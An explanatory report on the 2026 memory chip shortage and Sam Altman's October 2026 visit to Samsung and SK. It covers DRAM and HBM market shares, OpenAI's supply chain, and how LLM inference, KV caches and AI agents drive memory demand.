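# The memory chip shortage and Sam Altman's October 2026 visit to Samsung

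## Memory chips, their makers and OpenAI's data centers

On Saturday, October 31, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives at a company training center in Yongin, south of Seoul. Memory chips were scarce worldwide, and Samsung Electronics is the largest maker of them. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* presented the visit as a search for memory for OpenAI's data centers, and Wang (2026), in *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens*, also linked it to tightening supplies. Samsung, however, described the event as a leadership seminar on how companies should use AI, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). Altman also met the chairman of SK Group that day. SK Group is the parent of SK hynix, the second-largest memory maker. TechRadar's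 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* noted that neither Samsung nor OpenAI announced a supply deal.

### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

A processor keeps very little data on its own chip, so most of what a running program needs sits in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the fast working memory that news reports usually call RAM. A DRAM chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every bit more than ten times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory, also called NAND, keeps its contents without power but is far slower, so a computer copies data from a flash drive into DRAM before working on it.

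In an ordinary server, DRAM chips sit on modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots near the central processor (CPU). The usual server module is the RDIMM, which usually carries a generation of DRAM called DDR5. Phones, laptops and some AI servers use a low-power variety called LPDDR, which, like DDR5, is conventional DRAM.

AI calculations run mostly on accelerators, processors built for that purpose. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and several companies design their own chips. An accelerator performs so many multiplications at once that ordinary memory modules cannot supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The industry therefore uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer stacks DRAM chips, commonly eight or twelve of them, and joins them with vertical connections that run through the silicon. A chip at the bottom, called the "base die", links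 the stack to the GPU. The stack goes into the same package as the accelerator, a few millimeters from the processor, where there is room for far more wires than a plug-in module could have.

Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. A DDR5 module with 64 data wires, each carrying 6.4 gigabits per second, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM3E, the previous generation, has 1,024 wires, and a stack of HBM4, which reached the market in 2026, has 2,048. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24, gives the speed of Samsung's HBM4 as 11.7 gigabits per second per wire. One stack therefore delivers roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second, nearly sixty times as much as the DDR5 module. The speed per wire rose only 22% over the fastest HBM3E, so most of the improvement came from doubling the number of wires.

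HBM costs more to make than conventional DRAM because stacking takes extra steps, a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack, and the base die is an additional chip. Buyers have therefore paid much more for a gigabyte of HBM than for a gigabyte in a module. HBM may not always earn its maker more, however, because the extra manufacturing costs can exceed the difference in price. In October 2025, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecast in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. In line with that forecast, conventional DRAM prices rose far faster than HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, in 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*.

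### The same wafers and factories

Both products start as the same kind of wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Over a few months, a factory builds the memory circuits on it layer by layer and then saws it into individual chips. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. How many gigabytes those wafers yield depends on how small the circuits are, how many of the chips work and which product the factory is making. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's preliminary agreements of October 2025 with Samsung and SK outlined demand equal to 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. This figure, often cited in coverage of OpenAI, was a target and not a binding order.

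HBM differs from conventional DRAM in chip design and, above all, in what happens after the wafer is finished. Chips for HBM go to stacking and packaging lines, which Samsung runs in South Chungcheong province. The base die comes from a different kind of factory. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometer line in its contract chipmaking business, 박 notes. The memory layers, though, are made with processes that also produce conventional DRAM.

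In 2026, for example, SK hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval of the chips, according to TrendForce's account as summarized in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Full production slipped to the third quarter, and in the meantime SK hynix switched part of the capacity to DDR5 for servers and to LPDDR5. Capacity can also be switched to HBM, which leaves fewer wafers for laptop memory. A shortage of one product can therefore lead to a shortage of the other, after a delay of some months while the wafers are processed.

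### Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make most of the world's DRAM. The industry's DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's latest figures, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Samsung took $72.8 billion of that, SK hynix $55.3 billion and Micron $39.8 billion. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives Counterpoint's second-quarter estimates for HBM alone.

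| Maker | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q2 2026 (TrendForce) | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 (TrendForce) | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 39.4% | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 24.9% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | about 23% | 20.6% | 18% |

Micron's second-quarter DRAM share here is calculated from its revenue and growth in the following quarter, and the HBM column adds up to 101% because of rounding. A fourth company, China's CXMT, had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond sell older types of chip and are much smaller.

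Coverage of Altman's trip relied on Samsung and SK hynix's combined second-quarter shares, about 64% of DRAM revenue and about 83% of HBM revenue. Both figures are sound, but they measure different markets, so the HBM figure should not be treated as a stronger version of the DRAM figure.

HBM is a kind of DRAM, so the DRAM total already includes it, and the 83% is a share of a fairly small part of that total. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권. That is about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK hynix's, based on TrendForce's totals. Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, and its estimates deserve some caution. Its growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in HBM in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix ahead by 50% to 33%, so the estimates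 are a better guide to the rough size of HBM revenue than to which company leads. Even if they were half the true figures, conventional DRAM would still have brought in about three quarters of the two companies' DRAM revenue.

A company's market share can also change for reasons that have little to do with how well it is doing. SK hynix's share of the DRAM market fell four percentage points to 25% in the second quarter, by Counterpoint's figures. It was still the largest seller of HBM by a wide margin. Counterpoint, cited in 钛媒体, says SK hynix gained less from the boom because it had committed more of its production to HBM than its rivals had, just as conventional DRAM prices were rising much faster. Its DRAM revenue rose 43.4% the next quarter, which TrendForce attributes to steep price increases on products for cloud customers.

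Revenue is also a poor guide to output when prices move this fast. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), show DRAM revenue at nearly five times its level a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year but fell as a share of DRAM revenue, because revenue from the DDR chips in servers and personal computers grew by 500%. HBM's falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that factories shipped less of it.

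TechRadar reported the 64% and 83% figures together and called HBM revenue "AI-specific". The label fits HBM because its buyers are overwhelmingly accelerator makers, but AI also needs other kinds of memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) attributes strong demand for HBM, low-power LPDDR5X and RDIMMs to AI training and AI agents. According to Counterpoint, each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of conventional DRAM. The two Korean companies' share of the memory in an AI data center is probably between 64% and 83%, depending on the mix of machines inside.

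### Stargate and the buyers between factory and data center

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building AI data centers with partners. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. They said they intended to spend $500 billion in the United States over four years. OpenAI later used the name for projects in other countries, and the October 2025 agreements with Samsung and SK are part of the programme. OpenAI does not own everything in Stargate. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle provides the computers and OpenAI pays to use them.

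OpenAI can depend heavily on Samsung's chips without ever ordering from Samsung, because up to three kinds of company stand between the factory and the data center.

Accelerator designers buy the HBM, and they normally have to secure it before they can sell an accelerator because it goes into the same package as the processor. Nvidia is the most important of these customers, and SK hynix owes much of its lead in HBM to being a key supplier to Nvidia, as Jie writes. The memory makers also depend on Nvidia, since HBM4 goes into its Rubin accelerators and a change in its production schedule changes how much HBM4 they can deliver. A data center operator that orders Nvidia's GPUs receives the HBM inside them and doesn't negotiate a separate HBM contract.

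Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro put the accelerators into complete machines. They also buy conventional memory modules for the CPUs and flash drives for storage.

The largest cloud operators often specify their own servers and deal directly with the memory makers. In the third quarter of 2026, North American cloud companies signed supply contracts lasting several years and then ordered still more RDIMMs. TrendForce names those extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose, according to Evertiq. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together will absorb 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Soaring prices explain part of that, so the percentages don't measure how many chips the companies are getting.

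OpenAI has mostly rented computing capacity from other companies, which negotiate with Samsung over memory prices. A memory shortage therefore reaches OpenAI as late servers or more expensive capacity. That is changing because OpenAI is developing its own accelerators with the chip company Broadcom, as Jie reports. Nvidia's supply of HBM does not cover chips that Nvidia does not sell, so OpenAI, or Broadcom on its behalf, has to find the memory stacks. This gives OpenAI a reason to talk to memory makers that it did not have when it only rented other companies' machines. Under an agreement, Samsung could sell memory directly to OpenAI or reserve part of its output for the companies that build OpenAI's servers and accelerators.

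## What happened at Samsung on October 31, 2026

Altman landed in South Korea on Friday night, October 30, for what Jie called a surprise visit. On Saturday he spoke with Samsung executives in Yongin and had lunch in Seoul with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won. He left that afternoon, according to a Herald Business report cited by TechRadar. Samsung announced the Yongin event and released photographs, but the accounts of the lunch come from unnamed people in the industry.

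### The seminar in Yongin

Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker, is one company in the Samsung group. The event took place at the group's Human Resources Development Center. *삼성 사장단 50명 만난 샘 올트먼…이재용의 'AI 경영' 속도* (박, 2026) describes the audience of about 50 as the *sajangdan*, Korean for the presidents of the group's companies. They came from the finance and biotechnology businesses as well as from electronics, so many of them have no part in selling memory.

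Before Altman joined them, the executives took a practical class in generative AI. They learned to gather scattered business records into a personal "knowledge store" and consult it when making decisions, and they compared how their companies were using AI. Ahn (2026) reported in *Samsung executives meet OpenAI's Altman to discuss AI strategy* that this was their second intensive course, after one in June. Samsung has trained about 2,300 executives since June and aims to reach every employee by February 2027. It also plans to use more AI services from outside companies, and OpenAI sells such services.

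The session with Altman was titled "The Next 10 Years Shaped by AI: The Enterprise's Choice". Samsung said the participants discussed the direction of AI technology, its uses and the business opportunities it might open. It said they also discussed how AI will change a company's decisions and organization, and what abilities its leaders will need. Samsung did not list memory supply among the topics, although "business opportunities" is broad enough to cover it.

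Altman reportedly told the executives that simply using AI would no longer secure a lasting advantage. Using it to move faster, make better products and get ahead of competitors is what counts, according to The Korea Times' summary of his remarks. Jie reported that he also hoped to deepen cooperation with Samsung. That could refer to memory, but Samsung companies also work with OpenAI on data centers, business software and a plan for floating data centers.

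Vice Chairman Jun Young-hyun, who heads Samsung's chip division, and Song Yong-ho, who runs the division's AI Center, attended the meeting, according to the broadcaster SBS, cited by TechRadar. The SBS report is the only source given here for Jun's attendance, but Song also appears in a photo supplied by OpenAI. It shows Altman giving him a Codex Micro, a $230 keypad with 13 keys for controlling OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews published the photo with 박 (2026), *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*.

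The ETNews article also names four OpenAI executives who traveled with Altman:

- Richard Ho, vice president for hardware
- Arvind KC, chief people officer, who is responsible for personnel
- Kiran Mani, head of the Asia-Pacific region and Japan
- Andreas Hartl, vice president for sales in the same region

The article describes them as members of the traveling party but doesn't specify who attended which meeting. Its wording also leaves open whether the party included anyone else.

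### The date and the order of the meetings

Samsung's announcement and Wang both date the meeting to October 31. Tom's Hardware mistakenly dated it to "Saturday, October 30", but October 30 was a Friday, the day Altman arrived.

Sources disagree on the order of Saturday's two meetings. According to the ETNews article, Altman's first appointment was with SK. 전 (2026) gave the same order in the headline *짧은 방한에도 최태원 먼저 만난 올트먼...하이닉스·SKT 경영진도 한자리에*, which emphasizes that Altman saw Chey first despite the short trip. Jie, writing a day later in the Korea Herald, put Samsung before the lunch, as did 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on CNBC's coverage.

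The publication times suggest that Altman visited Samsung before SK, as the Korea Herald reported. 황 (2026), in *삼성, 챗GPT 샘 올트먼과 'AI 혁신' 간담회…전사 AX 추진 가속*, reported at 2:02 p.m. on Saturday that Samsung had held the session. Ahn's article followed at 3:13 p.m. and includes a photograph of it. If Altman had gone to SK first, he would have had to finish lunch in Seoul, travel about 40 kilometers south to Yongin and meet the executives by about two o'clock. The time stamps don't rule this out, because companies sometimes send out announcements in advance, but a morning in Yongin, lunch in Seoul and an afternoon flight is more plausible. If that timetable is right, the order of the meetings is not evidence that Altman gave SK priority.

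### The lunch with SK

The lunch took place at an undisclosed location in Seoul, according to business circles cited in the Newsway article *최태원·올트먼 서울서 회동···SK·오픈AI 후속 협력 주목* (박, 2026). Executives from SK hynix and from SK Telecom, the group's mobile phone company, joined Chey, according to *최태원 SK 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…AI 협력 확대 주목* (권, 2026). SK hynix told CNBC that it could not confirm the meeting, 凤凰网 reports. The lunch very probably took place, since several Korean outlets reported it within hours and agree on the guests, though they may all have relied on the same few sources.

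Nobody has disclosed what Altman and Chey discussed. 권 thought they might have reviewed existing projects, because SK and OpenAI are already working on memory supply and on a data center in southwestern Korea. 이데일리's *최태원, 올트먼과 오찬 회동…HBM·AI 데이터센터 협력 논의 주목* (2026) listed the same two subjects as ones to watch. The Korea Times cited "pundits" who suggested that they had talked about HBM. The Newsway article described an HBM supply contract as a possible result of the lunch.

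### How memory became the stated purpose

Other outlets went further than the Korean reporters in describing the meeting's purpose. Bloomberg, in TechRadar's paraphrase, described it as an effort to deepen cooperation on memory chips and AI infrastructure during a worsening shortage. Tom's Hardware based its story on Bloomberg's and put "to secure more RAM" in the headline, a purpose that neither Samsung nor Altman had given. Farooqui (2026) opened *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with 50 Samsung executives to discuss AI* with the remark that everyone was chasing Samsung for memory and that Altman was the latest to make the trip, although the headline describes a meeting about AI.

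The claim became stronger as other sites repeated it. 凤凰网 credits CNBC with the view that OpenAI was locking up nearly 80% of the world's HBM capacity. The same article later gives that figure as Samsung and SK hynix's combined market share, and nothing known about the trip suggests that OpenAI asked for all of their capacity. InternetUA's *Сем Альтман зустрівся з керівниками Samsung для обговорення майбутнього ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian repost, reports as fact that Altman and Samsung discussed further cooperation in chip production. It also notes that the heads of Nvidia and AMD had made earlier trips to Korea. Those trips make it more plausible that Altman's visit was about memory, but they are not evidence of what he discussed.

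The reporters had reasons for the inference. In a podcast released two days before the trip, Altman had complained about how the world uses its memory, and Samsung had just said its 2027 HBM was sold out. TechRadar was more careful than most, calling a push for more RAM a reasonable reading but not a certain one, and noting that neither side had confirmed any talks about chip prices or investment.

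### Altman's earlier dealings with Samsung and SK

Altman had been meeting the two memory makers for almost three years, and some of those meetings were plainly about chips. Lee (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is meeting the world's top two producers*, reported for Bloomberg that in January 2024 he was considering a move into chip production. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics-SK Hynix... Altman's Packed 19 Hours*, he reached Samsung's chip plant in Pyeongtaek at about nine in the morning on his visit that month and met Kyung Kye-hyun, then head of the chip business. He went to SK hynix's plant in Icheon in the afternoon and met Chey in the evening. He had planned to stay for six hours. Industry officials cited in The Korea Times' *Creator of ChatGPT visits Samsung Electronics' chip factory* (2024) said that the Pyeongtaek visit concerned joint development of AI chips.

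He returned in February 2025, two weeks after the announcement of Stargate, with meetings planned at Samsung and SK hynix, according to Fortune (2025). His next visit, that October, produced the letters of intent on memory for Stargate. OpenAI announced the partnerships after Altman met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, together with Chey and Samsung Electronics' chairman, Lee Jae-yong. Jun Young-hyun attended the signing at Samsung's offices in Seoul, along with the heads of Samsung's shipbuilding, construction and computer services companies, according to Daum's *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project*. The next day, six members of OpenAI's research and development staff went to the Pyeongtaek plant to confirm that Samsung could supply memory, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Visits Samsung Electronics Pyeongtaek Campus*.

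The October 2026 visit is most closely related to a trip to Korea that Altman planned for June 14 and 15, 2026, but did not make. The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to visit Korea for talks with major tech firms* (2026) reported that he would lecture at Samsung's offices in Suwon on how AI changes work, and that he would also meet with the internet companies Naver and Kakao. According to SamMobile (2026), he planned to meet Jun and TM Roh, who heads Samsung's phone and appliance business. Newswav's *Sam Altman heads to South Korea to deepen artificial intelligence ties* reported that the talks at Samsung were expected to cover memory for Stargate and Samsung's use of ChatGPT.

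Altman cancelled the trip a few days before it was due to begin, for personal reasons according to 박's report on the seminar. SamMobile mentioned reports that OpenAI and Samsung had paused work on a custom AI chip, but did not claim that this was the cause.

Lee Jae-yong went to see Altman instead. Both men attended an AI summit in San Francisco on July 24, and OpenAI announced a meeting with senior executives from both companies at its headquarters the following morning. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong and Altman Discuss AI Infrastructure Collaboration at OpenAI Headquarters* listed HBM, other DRAM and contract chipmaking as expected topics. The companies did not disclose the agenda (Song, 2026, *Lee Jae-yong Meets with Altman at OpenAI Headquarters*). Chey also spoke with Altman at the summit, reportedly about long-term cooperation on AI infrastructure.

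Altman had therefore seen the chairmen of both groups about three months before he came to Yongin. Supply is much more likely to be discussed at a small meeting like that than at a seminar for 50 people, most of whom have nothing to do with memory. 박's report mentions Lee's July visit but does not list him as attending the seminar.

### Memory buyer or software seller

The presence of Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, is the best evidence that Altman came to Korea for hardware, since a talk on management would not have required Ho. But Ho's work with Samsung may involve more than memory. In September 2026 Harrison Kim, the general manager of OpenAI Korea, told reporters that joint production and research on next-generation chips was one of the areas where OpenAI had made the most progress with Samsung. TechSpot, which reported the remark, noted that Kim gave no details of the chips or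 of Samsung's role. OpenAI is having the first chip of its own, Jalapeño, made by Samsung's Taiwanese rival TSMC. Ho could have been in Korea to discuss memory for OpenAI's accelerators, the manufacture of a later chip, or both.

Jun's attendance is only weak evidence that the visit concerned a memory supply agreement. He runs the division that makes Samsung's memory and would certainly take part in any large supply agreement. But he is also one of the most senior people in the group, and Samsung had invited its company presidents, so he would probably have attended anyway. Song's job fits the seminar's subject, and the gift he received was an accessory for one of OpenAI's software products.

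The other three OpenAI executives' jobs fit a visit to a customer. A head of sales and a regional manager have clear reasons to meet a company that buys ChatGPT. A chief people officer could speak to managers about training and organization, but would have little to add to a negotiation over memory chips.

Samsung is a very large OpenAI customer. Kim called its use of ChatGPT "one of the largest-scale deployments of ChatGPT globally", with employees in Korea and abroad using it for research and development, marketing and sales. But OpenAI has to compete for that business. In June Samsung told staff in the division that makes its phones, televisions and appliances that they could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude at work. Samsung was also planning to train its entire workforce by February and to use more outside services, so OpenAI had good reason to send its chief executive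 to speak to the people who run Samsung's companies.

Korea is also a fast-growing market for OpenAI. At the end of August, ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, had about 28 times as many users at Korean companies and institutions as a year earlier. OpenAI did not disclose the number of users.

The June plans also support this reading. Altman had already agreed to lecture at Samsung on AI in the workplace, so the October seminar looks in part like that lecture, moved to a new date and given to a more senior audience. He went to a training center this time, whereas the earlier visits about chips were to factories. Altman toured several in January 2024, and OpenAI sent researchers to one in October 2025.

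One change from the June plans suggests an interest in memory. In June, Altman intended to see Naver and Kakao, and industry sources thought he was unlikely to meet SK. Accounts of the October trip mention meetings with Samsung and SK but not with either internet company. Altman had less than a day in Korea and spent part of it with SK, so the lunch is better evidence of interest in memory than the seminar is. However, SK Telecom executives were at the lunch, which makes data centers almost as likely a subject as memory.

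The evidence supports Samsung's description of the seminar. Altman or Ho probably also talked about chips with someone at Samsung or SK that day, but nobody who was present has publicly confirmed it. Samsung's silence is not evidence against such talks, because the company rarely discusses its buyers. When reporters asked about Kim's remarks in September, it said it could not confirm information about customers. On November 6, TechRadar still reported no new memory agreement.

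## Why AI data centers need so much memory

Every company that runs large language models needs a lot of memory, much of it for inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests.

### From prompt to answer

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training, and a service has to load all of them into its accelerators' memory before it can answer anything. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 for anyone to download, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 470 GB, more than the 288 GB of memory on Nvidia's current flagship GPU, Rubin.

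In the first stage of answering, called prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens of the prompt together. Each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The model uses these lists of numbers to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The accelerator stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the accelerator reads the weights it needs and the KV cache of the conversation so far. It then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache, so the cache grows until the conversation ends.

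*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that calculating speed often limits prefill, while memory limits decode. In prefill, the accelerator can read a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, but in decode for a single user, it has to read the weight again for each token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts single-user decode at about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights. By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU can perform about 900 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so almost all of its calculating power would be idle with a single user.

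Qwen3-235B-A22B reads less data for each token because most of its weights are divided into "experts". Each layer has 128 experts, and each token uses only eight of them. About 22 billion weights are active for any one token, so the model reads 44 GB instead of 470 GB. All 470 GB must still stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

### The size of the KV cache

For a model with ordinary attention layers, the size of the cache in bytes is:

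2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 94 layers and 4 KV heads for Qwen3-235B-A22B. ApX, a catalog of model specifications, lists a head dimension of 128, and the configuration file of a smaller Qwen3 model on Hugging Face has the same value. At two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes of memory, or about 0.19 MB. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes 25 GB, and 19 such conversations take more memory than the model itself.

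### Bandwidth, capacity and batching

Bandwidth sets a ceiling on the speed of decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Two Rubin GPUs together have 576 GB of HBM and can read 38.5 terabytes per second. If they ran Qwen3-235B-A22B for one user, they would read 44 GB for each token at the start of a conversation and could produce at most 875 tokens per second. Once the conversation reached 131,072 tokens, they would also have to read the 25 GB cache for each new token, and the maximum would fall to about 560 tokens per second.

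Real decoding speeds are lower than memory bandwidth alone would allow. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decoding on four Nvidia GPUs with models of seven to eight billion weights. The L4, a slow and inexpensive GPU, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100, with eleven times the L4's bandwidth, reached only 27%. Faster memory therefore doesn't speed up a small model in proportion.

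Running a large service one user at a time would be too expensive, so operators use batching. The accelerator works on the next token of many conversations together, reading the weights once for all of them. But every conversation still needs its own cache, and *TileLens* (2026) points out that the memory eventually fills up and the operator cannot add more users.

In the Qwen3 example, the weights leave 106 GB free on the two GPUs, enough to cache about 550,000 tokens. That is 67 conversations of 8,192 tokens or four of 131,072. Together, the 67 short conversations use nearly all the experts, so the GPUs read almost their entire memory at each step. They can do this about 67 times a second, so they can generate at most roughly 4,500 tokens per second across all users. The four long conversations could get only about 700 tokens per second in total, assuming that each token's experts are effectively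 random.

*Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, the instructions for running a much larger 2026 model on the serving program vLLM, describes a similar trade-off. 70 GiB of cache is enough for 25 requests at once if each is limited to 262,144 tokens, or 506 if each is limited to 9,240.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens all the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The total was 20 billion tokens per second if each prompt had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Memory is only one cause of that drop. The estimate also assumed that the GPUs processed every prompt from the beginning, and the amount of calculation this takes grows faster than the length of the prompt. A service can skip most of that calculation by keeping the cache from the previous request,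 but then it has to store that cache.

### Memory in Nvidia's current systems

Nvidia sells its largest AI systems as racks of 72 GPUs. The Blackwell figures below come from Epoch AI's rack totals, divided by 72 where necessary, and the Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia.

| System | HBM per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | HBM per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 13.4 TB |
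| GB300 (Blackwell) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 20.7 TB |
| Vera Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 20.7 TB |

Vera Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of GB300 but no more HBM, so it can read its memory much faster but hold only about the same number of long conversations. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4 with a total bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, or 2.4 TB/s per stack, which is below the top speed of Samsung's HBM4. Nvidia earlier gave a higher total of 22 TB/s, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

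Each of the rack's 36 Vera CPUs also has up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a type of conventional DRAM. This adds as much as 54 TB to the rack, 2.6 times the amount of HBM. Wccftech notes that each CPU has three times the memory capacity of the previous generation, and DIGITIMES compares the memory in one rack to that of 4,500 premium smartphones. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center includes 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with 12 petabytes (12,000 TB) of HBM4 and up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR5X.

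Many racks will probably have less LPDDR5X. In June 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the amount on each module. Memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of the low-power DRAM that Nvidia expected to need. The cut would leave about 27 TB of LPDDR5X per rack, which is still more than the rack's HBM. Nvidia planned to use the chips it saved to build more modules, so TrendForce did not count the change as a fall in demand.

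In August, TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering using less HBM, or an older generation of it, in its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra. Cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the memory in their ordinary servers in the first half of the year. Because of the shortage, new servers have less memory than their designers would have liked.

### Why agents need more

An agent is a program in which a model works on a task in many steps. It might search for a document, read it, run some code and decide what to do next. The program usually adds the result of each step to the context, which is the text the model takes into account. At the next step, the model needs the KV cache for all of that text.

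Coding agents read far more than they write. In the median call logged in *TraceLab* (2026), the model used about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. A context of that length would take up 23 GB of memory in Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the model would need all of it to write an answer of perhaps 150 words. The services running the models found 95.7% of the input tokens in a cache, so they did not have to process them again. Sessions also last a long time, with a median of 36 minutes between a coding agent's first and last requests in *CacheWise* (2026).

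*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft AI services. In one of them, Deep Research, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens at the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth. Because Microsoft's models are confidential, the paper estimated memory use as if every model had the cache layout of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. On that assumption, the largest 1% of sessions each needed at least 81.6 GiB, more than the memory of an H100.

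At the peak, 11,358 Deep Research sessions were open. Keeping every cache at its full size from the first call to the last would have taken 501.8 TB of memory, equal to the HBM in 24 Vera Rubin racks. The models were running for only 5.6% of the time that the caches occupied memory, and the rest was spent waiting for a tool to run or a person to read the last answer.

This estimate is high and depends heavily on the model. Llama-2-70B stores 327,680 bytes per token, and the total would be about 295 TB with Qwen3-235B-A22B's layout.

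Reasoning models also fill the cache with their own output, because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Their average output has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to 30,000 to 40,000 tokens per question, according to Nvidia figures reported in 卜's *AI推理如何创造新的内存需求*. That output alone would take up six to eight gigabytes in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Agents also increase the need for conventional DRAM, because their tools and code run on CPUs, which use this type of memory. AI servers have usually had one CPU for every four or eight GPUs. The same article cites a TrendForce forecast that agents will move the ratio of CPU to GPU work toward one to one.

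Agents already account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found agents used about five times as many tokens as people did. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) gives the totals as 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, and connects them with the memory shortage. Agents don't necessarily need five times the memory, though, because many of their tokens are the same context, counted again with each call, and a service needs to store that context only once.

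### Ways to use less memory

Operators can store each number in fewer bits to save memory. At four bits per weight, Qwen3-235B-A22B would shrink from 470 GB to about 118 GB. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but takes up only 500 GB at that precision.

The same approach works for the cache. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) tested a model with 27 billion weights and found that eight-bit storage let the model cache 1.8 to 1.9 times as many tokens. Any change in its task scores was within run-to-run variation. The four-bit method in *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) shrank the cache for 200,000 tokens from 71.88 to 20.27 GiB. The saving is 3.5-fold rather than fourfold because the format also stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers. Average accuracy fell by less than half a point on two Qwen3 models.

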